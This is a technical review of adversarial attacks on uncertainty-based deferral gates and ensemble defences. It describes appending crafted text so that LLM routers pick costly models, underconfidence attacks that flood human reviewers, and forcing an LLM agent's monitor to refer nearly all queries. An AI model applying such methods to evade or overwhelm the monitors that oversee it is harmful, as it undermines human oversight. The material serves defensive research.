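A language-model router reads a query and decides whether a cheap model can answer it or an expensive one is needed. Montreuil and colleagues treat this routing as learning to defer, with models in place of experts. Some systems are closer to a conventional gate because they run the cheap model first and pass the query on only if a trained scorer rates the answer as unreliable. An attacker has to influence the answer's score in these systems, but needs only the query to mislead a router that decides before any model answers.

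*Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) showed that adding a short, specially chosen sequence of text to a query can make a router choose the expensive model. The same sequence works on many queries, so the attacker doesn't need to search for a new one each time. The attack succeeded against open-source and commercial routers, including ones whose parameters the attacker didn't know, and didn't make the answers worse. Filtering out unnatural text was not an effective defence, because the attacker could find sequences that read naturally enough to pass.

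This is the counterpart of an underconfidence attack, since the router treats an easy query as a hard one. It shows that learned deferral rules for text have the same kind of weakness as those for images, and that an attacker may be able to reuse one change with almost no extra effort. If a system used a similar router to choose which queries a person sees, the same approach might fill that person's queue with easy queries.

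Tricking a router does a different kind of harm from avoiding human review. The operator loses money when a user gets the expensive model without paying for it, but the user's answer is at least as good. To avoid human review, an attacker would have to make a difficult query look easy, and success at raising a router's score doesn't establish how hard it is to lower it. A rule for human review also has to predict when a mistake would matter, whereas a router learns which model is good enough for the price. Finally, a person who reads the query may notice the added text and ask why it is there, while the expensive model just answers it.

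## Attacks that overload human reviewers

An attacker who can't get an error past an uncertainty check can still do damage by filling the reviewers' queue with cases that don't need human review. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller et al., 2024) gives the example of a hospital system that uses a model's uncertainty to decide whether a patient's data are sufficient for a diagnosis. An attacker with no medical knowledge could raise the uncertainty for every patient, without knowing which predictions are correct, and the hospital would carry out unnecessary analyses.

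### Making good predictions look doubtful

An underconfidence attack moves probability away from the predicted class until the class probabilities are nearly equal, but keeps the predicted class the most probable. Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and an attack changes them to 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. The prediction stays the same, but predictive entropy rises from 0.39 to 1.10 nats, almost the maximum for three classes.

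Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, set an easier goal. Their attack minimises

p(predicted class) − p(runner-up)

and rejects any change that alters the predicted class. Only the runner-up has to catch up, so the attack might end at 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. A gate that requires a confidence of 0.8 would defer this case as well as the level one. A gate with an entropy threshold of 0.8 nats would accept it, because the entropy is only 0.74.

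In Obadinma and colleagues' main experiments, the attacker could not see inside the network. The attack changed random square patches of the image and kept a change only if it narrowed the gap. This works only if the system returns its confidence with every answer. The perturbation budget was 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels, ten times the budget at which Galil and El-Yaniv's attack already did severe damage. The experiments covered two architectures, ResNet-50 and the Vision Transformer (ViT), on 500 images from each of three datasets.

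| Images | Network | Accuracy | Average confidence before | Average confidence after | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 88.1% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 43 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT | 93.5% | 88.2% | 40.4% | 62 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | ResNet-50 | 96.6% | 93.6% | 60.5% | 260 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | ViT | 96.1% | 82.5% | 53.6% | 274 |
| German traffic signs | ResNet-50 | 97.2% | 98.0% | 59.1% | 103 |
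| German traffic signs | ViT | 94.7% | 92.2% | 49.8% | 88 |

Accuracy stayed the same because the attack never changed a label. The table doesn't give the number of deferrals, but since confidence averaged 46.5%, at least four in ten images must have fallen below 80%.

Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. On CIFAR-100, attacks starting from 90% confidence needed a median of 6 queries to lower ResNet-50's confidence by ten points and 31 to raise it by about ten. Part of the difference arises because going from 90% to 99% removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, while a ten-point drop only about doubles it. Starting from 80%, the gap was much smaller, with 4 queries to lower confidence and 7 to raise it.

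Obadinma and colleagues also attacked an ensemble that averaged a ResNet-50 and a ViT, using changes computed on the ViT alone. The ensemble's average confidence fell from 92% to 71% with the patch attack and to 64% with a gradient attack. They conclude that an ensemble doesn't fully protect against calibration attacks. Their figures imply that the gradient attack caused errors. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.8 percentage points, so accuracy was at most about 69%, compared with at least 89% before. The attack preserved the ViT's labels but evidently changed many of the ensemble's, and deferring those cases to a human would have been correct.

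If a gate uses disagreement alone, the attacker has to make the members disagree, because the gate accepts a case on which they are all unsure in the same way. That may be easy, since one member out of five confidently making a different prediction can be enough to make the gate defer. An attack that transfers to only some members can therefore help fill the review queue, even though it would fail to hide an error.

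Some systems express uncertainty as a set of possible answers. Conformal prediction uses labelled cases to choose a set of classes that includes the correct one with a stated probability, such as 90%, and an operator can defer any case whose set is too large to act on. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, enlarge these sets by maximising

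Σ σ( (score of class k − score of the correct class) / T )

where the sum runs over the classes, σ squeezes each term to between 0 and 1, and a small T makes the sum close to a count of the classes that outscore the correct one. The attacker needs the correct label but not the operator's threshold. On three image datasets, this produced larger sets than existing attacks did. It isn't a pure underconfidence attack, though, because the sum is large only when wrong classes score above the right one, so the top prediction is then usually wrong too.

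### More deferrals than reviewers

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a day, the gate defers 400 of them (4%), and the reviewers can handle 500. An attacker then alters 300 cases a day that would have passed, so that the gate defers them too. The reviewers now receive 700 cases a day and leave 200 unreviewed, which creates a backlog of 1,000 after five days. If the attack then stops, the reviewers have time for only 100 old cases a day, so they need another ten days to catch up.

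To compare the operator's several possible responses, suppose that predictions are wrong for 48 of the 9,600 cases normally accepted and 100 of the 400 normally deferred. Suppose also that the attacker alters only correct predictions and that the reviewers correct every error they see.

| Response | Cases reviewed per day | Errors that get through per day | Cases left without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
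| No attack | 400 | 48 | None |
| Raise the threshold until 500 are deferred | 500 | 88 | None |
| Keep the threshold and let the queue grow | 500 | 48 | 200 more each day |
| Review a random 500 of the 700 and accept the rest | 500 | About 77 | None |
| Switch off automatic decisions | 500 | None | 9,500 each day |

Raising the threshold releases the 200 deferred cases with the lowest uncertainty scores. If the attacker has pushed the altered cases to very high scores, all 200 come from the ordinary deferrals. If 40 of these are wrong, as assumed in the table, selective risk rises from 0.50% to 0.93%. The attacker's 300 harmless cases still take up most of the reviewers' day. If the attacker had pushed the scores just over the old threshold, raising it would have released altered cases first and done no harm. An attacker who expects the operator to raise the threshold therefore has a reason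 to push the scores as high as possible.

Galil and El-Yaniv describe the same choice between covering fewer cases and accepting more mistakes. If the attacker also lowers the uncertainty scores of wrong predictions, the choice gets worse because the released cases contain more errors. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) found that under strong attacks uncertainty no longer separated correct predictions from wrong ones, even in models trained to resist such attacks. A higher threshold also makes a joint attack easier, because an input that has only just crossed the decision boundary is still uncertain and the old threshold might have caught it. An attacker could fill the queue, wait for the operator to raise the threshold, and then submit the inputs they most want misclassified.

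Random sampling does better than a higher threshold in this example because the attacker can't influence which cases the reviewers see. Letting the queue grow causes no extra errors, but with a backlog of 1,000 a new case waits two days, which may be acceptable for an insurance claim but not for an emergency scan. Switching off automatic decisions helps an attacker who wants to disrupt the service, because it causes far more disruption than the 300 altered cases could directly. If the system has several specialists, the attacker may need fewer cases to overload one, since Montreuil and colleagues showed that an attack can redirect cases to a chosen expert.

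### Signs of an attack

Operators can notice this kind of attack because it makes the review queue grow. *ConfGuard* (2026) tested a monitor for a language-model agent that helps plan machine maintenance. The monitor refers a query to human planners when the sensor readings differ too much from the data used to calibrate it. An attacker who could alter the readings forced it to refer 96.1% of queries in one setting and 98.8% in another. The agent took no wrong action, but the planners had to do nearly all the work. *ConfGuard* calls this attack "loud" because a referral rate far above the normal range across many machines is evidence of an attack.

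A smaller attack is harder to detect. In the illustration, the deferral rate rises from 4% to 7%, or from 400 deferrals a day to 700. If cases were independent, the daily count would usually stay within about 40 of 400, so 700 would be obvious. But an attacker needs only a little over 100 extra deferrals a day to make the backlog grow, and an increase that small could be mistaken for the effect of a new camera or a seasonal change in the cases.

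Reviewers who know that an attack is under way still have to work out which cases were altered. Obadinma and colleagues tested three published detectors on ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100. Against the standard version of the patch attack, a detector ranked an altered image as more suspicious than a clean one 90% to 100% of the time. Against the underconfidence version, this fell to between 54% and 90%, compared with 50% for guessing.

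Reviewers' decisions can also help reveal an attack. In the illustration, the share of deferred predictions that turn out to be wrong falls from 25% to 14% during the attack. A model that is right much more often than its confidence implies may be under attack, or its operator may have deliberately made it underconfident. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender trains its model to be unsure about that group, which sends them into a long review process. With C classes, the training target for the group gives the correct class a probability of e + (1 − e)/C and every other class (1 − e)/C. With ten classes and e set to 0.1, these are 0.19 and 0.09, so the model still gives the right answer but with very little confidence.

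This scheme does not alter any inputs, and an audit of accuracy would not detect it. Rabanser and colleagues propose that an auditor compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on a reference dataset. A cryptographic proof would show that the results come from the deployed model without revealing its parameters. The check works only if the reference data include the affected group.

### What happens when a person looks

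Small changes to an image usually don't affect how a person reads it. A reviewer who receives an altered scan can therefore usually still give the right answer, in which case an underconfidence attack only wastes the reviewer's time.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed altered photographs to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds each. They computed the changes on ten networks at once, with an added layer that imitated the blurring at the edge of human vision. No pixel changed by more than 32 levels out of 255. The changes were visible but generally not enough to alter what an unhurried person would see. Participants chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. For cats and dogs, 29 of 35 participants were less accurate on the altered images than on the originals. Accuracy fell less when the researchers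 turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it, so the loss was not simply due to poorer image quality. In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers. Those who saw, for example, an aeroplane altered to resemble a dog chose "dog" over "cat" more often than chance.

The changes generally did not mislead people who had no time limit, and even an overloaded reviewer looks for much longer than a tenth of a second. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) later found a weaker effect without a time limit, in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They let people look for as long as they liked at two altered copies of the same picture and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. Changes of only two brightness levels slightly biased people's choices towards the copy altered in that direction. People had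 to choose between two similar pictures, so the result doesn't show that a reviewer would misread a case.

Seeing the model's answer probably misleads reviewers more than the altered pixels do. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. If these results apply to deferred cases, reviewers may approve many of the errors that the gate has caught. Hiding the model's answer until the reviewer has recorded a judgement would avoid this influence.

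The confidence a model displays also affects how much people trust it. Obadinma and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues in which people relied more on a model when it reported high confidence. They also cite 2023 experiments by Dhuliawala and colleagues in which a few confident errors damaged users' trust and performance for a long time. Correct answers given with low confidence also reduced trust, though by less. An underconfidence attack produces many such answers, so reviewers might stop trusting the model or taking its warnings seriously.

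Time pressure makes reviewers less accurate even without an attack. In a small pilot study, *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors* (2015), Sokolovskaya, Shinde and colleagues asked five radiologists to read abdominal CT scans at their normal speed and at twice that speed. The rate of major misses rose from 10% to about 27%. The table of responses above assumed that reviewers correct every error, which is less realistic when an operator asks them to work faster to clear a backlog. Only Elsayed and colleagues and Veerabadran and colleagues used adversarially altered inputs, and the studies of displayed answers, confidence and speed had no attacker.

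The EU AI Act covers both human oversight and attacks on inputs for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes staying aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output and being able to override or stop it. Article 15 requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's outputs or performance, including, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make the model err. An underconfidence attack leaves the prediction correct, so it fits the general duty of resilience better than the specific one on inputs that cause errors. Neither article limits how many cases a reviewer may handle. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such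 as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

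## Ensembles trained to disagree under attack

An attack gets past a disagreement gate when one change to the input pushes most members towards the same error. Ordinary training does little to prevent this because it trains each member separately. Several defences published since 2019 train the members together, with an extra loss term that rewards them for failing in different ways. This is meant to ensure that a change that misleads one member leaves the others unaffected or pushes them towards other classes, so that the attack can be detected from their disagreement.

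To estimate how much protection this could give, suppose that near the input every member's loss rises linearly with the same slope g, and that the attacker can move the input a straight-line distance ε. If all K members have the same gradient, the attacker can raise every loss by εg. If the gradients are perpendicular to each other, the best single direction raises each loss by only εg/√K. To get the same increase as before, the attacker must move the input about 1.7 times as far for three members and 2.2 times as far for five. If two of the gradients point in opposite directions, no direction raises every loss at once.

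### Different second choices

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, did not want the members to differ about the correct class, since that would cost accuracy. They made them differ about the wrong classes instead. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), removes the correct class's probability from each member's prediction and scales the remaining list of numbers to length one. Each list then defines a direction, and the diversity D is the squared volume that these directions span. D is 1 when they are all perpendicular and 0 when any two coincide. Training minimises

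(sum of the members' ordinary losses) − α · H(average prediction) − β · log D

where H is the entropy. Pang and colleagues set α to 2 and β to 0.5 in their main experiments.

The entropy term is necessary because the ordinary loss pushes all the probability onto the correct class. The entropy term keeps some probability on the wrong classes, and the diversity term determines which wrong classes each member puts it on. With three members and ten classes, the ideal solution has each member dividing its leftover probability equally among three wrong classes to which the other two assign no probability. An attack that pushes one member towards its most likely wrong class should then not push the others towards the same class.

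According to Pang and colleagues' formula, in the ideal solution at these settings, each member gives the correct class a probability of only 0.59 and each of its three wrong classes about 0.14. The members all choose the right answer, but their mutual information is 0.45 nats, more than the 0.319 nats of the divided ensemble in the first worked example. A gate that defers above 0.1 nats would therefore defer every ordinary image. Real networks may not reach the ideal solution, but an operator would still have to choose a new threshold or measure disagreement about the top class alone.

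Pang and colleagues trained three small ResNets on CIFAR-10. The ensemble's error rate on ordinary images was 6.56%, slightly lower than the 6.78% of a normally trained ensemble, although each member was less accurate. Under projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.01, its accuracy was 48.4%, compared with 23.4% for the normally trained ensemble. Training took about 10% longer. They also used the diversity D as a score for filtering out attacked images and found it effective, but they tested it with standard attacks not designed to keep D at its normal level.

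### Gradients that point in different directions

In the same year, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, worked on the gradients directly. For each training image, they compute the gradient of every member's loss with respect to the pixels, then the cosine of the angle between each pair of gradients. A cosine of 1 means that the same change raises both losses fastest. They want to reduce the largest cosine, but a maximum is awkward to optimise, so they use a smooth substitute:

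alignment = log Σ exp( cos(gᵢ, gⱼ) )

where the sum runs over all pairs of members. The training loss is the members' average loss plus 0.5 times this alignment.

ReLU, the usual activation function in image networks, sets many entries of the gradient to zero, which stops the alignment term from training the network. Kariyappa and Qureshi therefore replaced it with a version whose slope is never zero. They also added random noise to copies of the training images, so that the gradients would differ near each image as well as at the image itself.

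With two members, the cosine between the members' loss gradients can fall to −1, and then no small change to the input raises both losses. Five directions can't all oppose one another, so in an ensemble of five at least one pair must have a cosine of −0.25 or higher. Kariyappa and Qureshi claimed protection only against attackers who don't know the models' parameters.

### Why different gradients are not enough

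Liu and colleagues had already found on ImageNet that attacks can transfer between networks whose gradients are almost perpendicular. If the gradient of the loss changes quickly between nearby images, two ensemble members can have perpendicular gradients at the original image and nearly parallel ones a short distance away. An attack that computes the gradient only once can't exploit this, but projected gradient descent can, because it recomputes the gradient at every step.

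*TRS* (2021) puts this argument into a formula. For two networks, the probability that a targeted attack on one also succeeds on the other is at most

(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / [ ℓ − εB · (1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε² ]

provided the bottom line is positive. Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the networks' average losses on ordinary inputs, ℓ is the smallest loss that either has for the attacker's target class, B is the largest gradient and S is the highest cosine between the two gradients. The last quantity, β, limits how quickly a gradient can change from one point to another, so a smooth network has a small β.

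Suppose the two average losses add up to 0.2, ℓ is 5, and ε and B are both 1. With identical gradients (S = 1) and β = 0.5, the limit is 8%. Perpendicular gradients (S = 0) lower it only to 7.2%. Increasing β to 3 while keeping the gradients perpendicular raises the limit to 68%.

The training method in *TRS*, short for Transferability Reduced Smooth, therefore adds two terms for each pair of members:

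λₐ · |cos(g₁, g₂)| + λ_b · max( ‖g₁‖ + ‖g₂‖ )

The first term uses the absolute value of the cosine, so it favours perpendicular gradients over opposite ones. Opposite gradients would make the two members contradict each other. The second term takes the maximum over all points within a small distance of the training image. A short run of projected gradient descent finds the nearby point where the two gradients are largest, and training then shrinks both gradients at that point. Smaller gradients tend to make the network smoother.

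The experiments compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with attackers who knew all the parameters. The table gives the accuracy that each ensemble kept.

| Training | One step, budget 0.02 | 50 steps, budget 0.01 | 50 steps, budget 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 58.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| Kariyappa and Qureshi's alignment term | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| Perpendicular gradients only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
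| The same, with small gradients at the training images | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

The ensemble trained only for perpendicular gradients kept 56.1% accuracy under a one-step attack, but 0% under a 50-step attack with half the budget. A tester who used only the one-step attack would have ranked it above TRS. Shrinking the gradients only at the training images did not help much, so the search for the worst nearby point seems to have made the difference.

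The TRS figures come from its inventors' experiments, as the original ADP figures did. They also cover small changes. At a budget of 0.02, which is about five brightness levels, TRS's accuracy had already fallen to 15.1%. The accuracy figures don't show how a gate would have responded, because the misled members may have chosen the same wrong class or different ones.

### Gates that an informed attacker made unanimous

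Researchers had tried combining defences before 2019. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. Two of the three combinations tested relied on agreement. The inventors of each defence had tested it against attackers who didn't know about it. He, Wei and colleagues instead used an adaptive attack, on up to 100 images from a dataset.

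Feature squeezing runs one classifier on three versions of an image: the original, one with fewer colours and one smoothed to remove isolated pixels. It flags the image if any two of the predictions differ by more than a threshold. Its inventors reported 99.74% detection accuracy on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked images. To evade the detector, Warren He and colleagues computed gradients through the original and smoothed versions together. Reducing the colours destroys the gradient, so they checked that version after each step and kept the images that passed.

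The attack evaded the gate on every image. It changed CIFAR-10 images by an average of 0.60 (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), compared with 0.21 for an attack on an undefended network. The average disagreement score among the three predictions was lower on the attacked images (0.168) than on the originals (0.225), so an operator who ranked cases by disagreement would have trusted the attacked images more.

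The other agreement-based defence used 21 networks to classify the ten handwritten digits. One network covered all the digits, and each of the others covered a subset, chosen partly from the digits that attacks most often confuse. The defence's inventors had found that attacked images split the vote and so received low confidence. To attack it, He and colleagues picked a wrong digit at random for each image, added up the losses of every network that could recognise that digit, and changed the image to minimise the total. Every attacked image then received a unanimous vote for the wrong digit. The changes had to be 81% larger than for a single network, so the defence did make the attack harder, but the digits were still easy to read.

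The third combination joined three detectors and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. This raised the change an attack needed on CIFAR-10 from 0.11 to 0.18. Attacks made against either of two detectors also evaded the third, Feinman and colleagues' density score, more than 90% of the time, so combining them added little. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) similarly used adaptive attacks to show that ensembles whose members receive differently transformed copies of the input were less robust than expected.

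### Retests of ensemble defences

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, three of them ensembles. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) re-examined a design that had attracted attention for scoring highly without adversarial training. The table gives accuracy under white-box attack on CIFAR-10, except in the last row.

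| Defence | First result | After the retest | Problem with the first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 48.4% at 0.01 | 0% at 0.01 | The attack stopped too early |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% at 0.031 | Under 5% at 0.031 | Numerical errors spoiled the gradients |
| EMPIR (mixed precision) | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 | No explicit analysis of adaptive attacks |
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | 62% at 0.031 | 11% at 0.031 | Randomness and the combining rule hid the gradients |
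| The same, on CIFAR-100 | 48% at 0.031 | 14% at 0.031 | The same |

Nothing in ADP's extra terms suggested that standard attacks would fail, but Pang and colleagues had tested it with attacks of only ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that ADP had apparently outperformed a network trained on adversarial examples, which was unlikely. Tripling the step size cut ADP's accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy then fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250. Attacking each image three times from different random starting points lowered it to 7%.

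They then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and works back towards the original along the decision boundary. After a few repetitions, the ensemble no longer classified any image correctly. The original evaluation had used several attacks, but three of them were close variants of one another, so they failed for the same reason.

The error-correcting defence trains each member on a different yes-or-no question. One network might learn to separate cats, ships and frogs from everything else, while another separates cats and trucks from the rest. Each class corresponds to a pattern of answers, and the system chooses the class whose pattern is closest to the members' outputs. Because the members learn different tasks, the designers expected attacks to transfer poorly between them.

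Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious because the ensemble still had almost 40% accuracy with a budget of 0.5. That budget lets an attacker turn every pixel mid-grey, which makes all images identical. The code converted each member's output to a probability and took its logarithm, then repeated both steps on the result, which ruined the gradients. Attacking the raw outputs solved the problem.

Tramèr and colleagues then leave it as an exercise for readers whether a disagreement gate would make the system more robust. With this gate, the system would answer only if every member's output matched the pattern exactly, and would reject the input otherwise. Their other results don't settle the question, because they measured whether the ensemble's answer was wrong, not how many members agreed on it. In He and colleagues' test with 21 networks, requiring unanimity made the attack harder but didn't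 stop it.

EMPIR takes a majority vote of three networks that store their numbers with different precision. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it by running 100 steps of projected gradient descent on the average of the three networks' probabilities. They hadn't expected this to be the best objective, because an attacker needs to fool only two of the three networks, but it reduced accuracy to 1.5% with less than a third of the budget used in the original test.

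### How an ensemble can hide its gradients

Researchers call it gradient masking when a model's gradients no longer point towards the nearest adversarial examples. The model is still vulnerable, but an attack that follows the gradients gets lost. Ensemble Everything Everywhere is a clear example. It consists of a single network that receives copies of the image at several resolutions, each with random noise, and makes a separate prediction at several of its layers. A rule called CrossMax then combines the layers' scores:

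1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives that class.
3. For each class, output the third-highest of the remaining scores.

The output for each class comes from the layer that ranks third, which is meant to stop one or two misled layers from deciding the result. A tiny change to the image can put a different layer in third place, making the gradient jump. The random noise also makes the gradient vary even when the image stays the same.

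Zhang and colleagues removed these obstacles one at a time. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.8% under AutoAttack and 54.0% under a plain attack with 500 steps. It fell to 32.6% when they computed the image changes on a copy of the model that used a simple average instead of CrossMax, then applied them to the real model. Averaging each gradient over many random draws of the noise reduced accuracy to 27.5%, and further steps and a different loss reduced it to 11.3%. They used 100 test images, so the figures are uncertain by a few points, which is far less than the overall drop.

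In this case, averaging exposed the gradients instead of hiding them, and it worked equally well in the attack on EMPIR. A plain average can still make a weak attack fail. Suppose three members give the correct one of two classes probabilities of 0.999, 0.999 and 0.9. If the members' raw scores are equally sensitive to the pixels, each member's influence on the gradient of the average is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability it gives the correct class. The influences are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.09, so the attack works almost entirely on the third member.

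Once that member's probability has fallen to 0.01, the average is 0.67 and the ensemble is still right. The third member's influence is 0.0099, still ten times either other member's, so the attack keeps pushing a member it has already misled. If the attack stops there, the ensemble looks robust and the gate appears to have caught an attack through disagreement. An attacker can avoid this by running many more steps, or by averaging the raw scores before they become probabilities, which gives every member the same influence.

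Testers can check for masked gradients before trusting a result. Zhang and colleagues replaced the last layer of the defended network with one trained so that every image had a misclassified neighbour within the attack budget. The original attack found these neighbours only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support any claim about the defence. The recommendations for testing Bayesian networks, such as raising the budget until the model fails, serve the same purpose.

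The defence had also seemed trustworthy because its gradients were interpretable. An attack that started from a blank image and aimed for "cat" produced an image with cat-like features, as it does on many robust networks. Zhang and colleagues' results show that a network can have interpretable gradients and still have very little robustness.

An earlier version of this retest reported incorrect results because a bug allowed changes ten times larger than the budget. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

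### What survived

According to *CARE* (2024), which reviewed earlier work on ensembles in security applications, it is still unclear whether ensembles make a system more robust. The evidence is better for Kariyappa and Qureshi's narrower claim about attackers who lack the parameters. They trained ensembles of five ResNets on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with image changes computed on a separate ensemble of the same design. The table gives the accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks. Ensemble adversarial training, in the third row, adds adversarial images made using another, fixed network to the training data.

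| Training | No attack | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 8.6% | 3.2% |
| Alignment term | 84.0% | 50.0% | 11.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.9% | 65.9% | 30.5% |
| Both | 84.7% | 71.3% | 46.3% |

The alignment term helped both on its own and when added to adversarial training, but adversarial training alone gave more protection than the term alone and reduced accuracy on ordinary images less. Kariyappa and Qureshi left to future work attacks computed on ensembles trained with the alignment term. An attacker who guessed that the operator used this method could train such an ensemble as a surrogate, and image changes computed on it might transfer better to the operator's ensemble.

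*TRS* reports a similar advantage under a harsher rule, in which the attacker has 18 attempts at each image and needs only one to succeed. With a budget of 0.06 on CIFAR-10, the TRS ensemble kept over 25% accuracy, while every other ensemble in the comparison kept less than 6%. These figures don't measure the further benefit that a gate may still defer a wrong answer if the attack misled only some of the members.

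Diversity also seems to help when the members are trained on adversarial examples. When Pang and colleagues added ADP to adversarial training, accuracy under projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.02 rose from 32.8% to 36.2%. They used the same ten-step attack that had overstated ADP's robustness, so the small gain is uncertain. Tramèr and colleagues retested ADP, but not in combination with adversarial training. They found that several other defences made adversarial training less effective, because the attack used in training was too weak to find the examples that mattered.

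*Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2021) builds diversity into adversarial training. Each member learns to classify images that an attack has altered to mislead it, and also trains on images altered to mislead the other members. On the other members' images, training reinforces the member's prediction where it tends to be right and raises the prediction's entropy where it tends to be wrong, so that the member spreads its probability over all the classes.

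The attacked member should then be right and the others either right or undecided, so the correct class has the highest average probability. Suppose there are ten classes, and one member gives the correct class a probability of 0.91 while the other gives every class 0.10. Mutual information is 0.38 nats, so a gate with a threshold of 0.1 defers. If an attack on the whole ensemble leaves both members undecided, mutual information is zero, so the gate would also need to check predictive entropy. Bui and colleagues report that a version of their method detects a wide range of adversarial examples with nearly perfect accuracy. Feature squeezing had similar results before He and colleagues attacked it, so this kind of detector needs the same test.

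The 2026 tests of language-model judges described earlier also support using committees whose members have different architectures. But those judges were not trained together to disagree, so the result is better evidence for variety in general than for any of the loss terms above.

### Searching for a model that disagrees

All these methods fix the members before the attacker arrives. Schweighofer and colleagues (2023), in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, proposed looking for disagreement separately on each input. They start from one trained network with weights w and search for other weights w′ that

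maximise the difference between the two networks' predictions on x, while keeping the training loss of w′ within γ of the training loss of w

where x is the new input and γ is a small allowance. The word "adversarial" here refers to the model, since the search alters the weights and leaves the input as it is. If the search finds a network that fits the training data about as well but gives a different answer on x, the data don't determine the answer and the uncertainty score should be high. If every such network gives the same answer, the score should be low. An ordinary ensemble might miss the disagreement because none of its five members happens to be a network that differs on this input.

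The search takes a lot of computation because it has to keep checking the training data. Suppose it tries to steer the network towards each of ten classes and takes 100 training steps for each. One case needs 1,000 training steps, while an ensemble of five needs five predictions. A system with 10,000 cases a day would run ten million training steps. Changing only the network's last layer takes much less computation, but the search then misses networks that have learned different features, which may be the ones that disagree. An operator could reserve the search for accepted cases where an error would do the most harm.

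If the system looks for a new disagreeing network each time, an attacker can't tune a change in the input to a fixed set of ensemble members. To lower the disagreement score, the attacker would need an input on which no network that fits the data well can be made to disagree. Raising the score might be easier because one disagreeing network is enough, so the method could cause more needless deferrals.

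Schweighofer and colleagues tested the method on unfamiliar images and on natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Nobody had optimised these inputs against the search, so this wasn't an adaptive test. An adaptive test would have to work around masked gradients, because an attacker can't easily compute a gradient through the search's hundreds of training steps. The attacker could instead run the search once, keep the disagreeing networks it finds, and alter the input until they agree with the original network on a wrong answer. The attacker could then run the search again on the altered input and add any new disagreeing networks to the set. If the search still found disagreement after many such rounds, that would be much stronger evidence of robustness than the failure of a standard attack.

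## Adversarial training as a defence of uncertainty estimates

Adversarial training is the usual way to protect a single network's predictions. In Kariyappa and Qureshi's experiments, training on adversarial images also protected an ensemble better than making its members' gradients differ. The training loss has no term for uncertainty, so any protection it gives a gate is a side effect, and researchers disagree about how large that effect is. Some have developed versions that train on attacks against the uncertainty score itself.

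Ordinary training looks for the weights w that give the lowest average loss on the training data. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average of the worst losses an attacker could cause:

min over w of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; w), y) ]

For the inner maximum, the attacker finds the change δ within the budget ε that raises the loss L most, and for the outer minimum, the defender chooses weights that keep even this loss low. Because the weights keep changing, training has to compute new attacks at every step, usually by projected gradient descent. With ten steps per attack, this takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. Some developers attack only half of the images in each batch, which improves accuracy on ordinary images but usually makes the network less robust, according to *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz,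 Hein and Schiele, 2019).

### The range an attacker can reach

In their 2024 study of adversarial training, revised in 2025, Ledda and colleagues argue that it protects uncertainty estimates without any special defence. Their measure is the uncertainty span:

span(x) = highest entropy reachable from x − lowest entropy reachable from x

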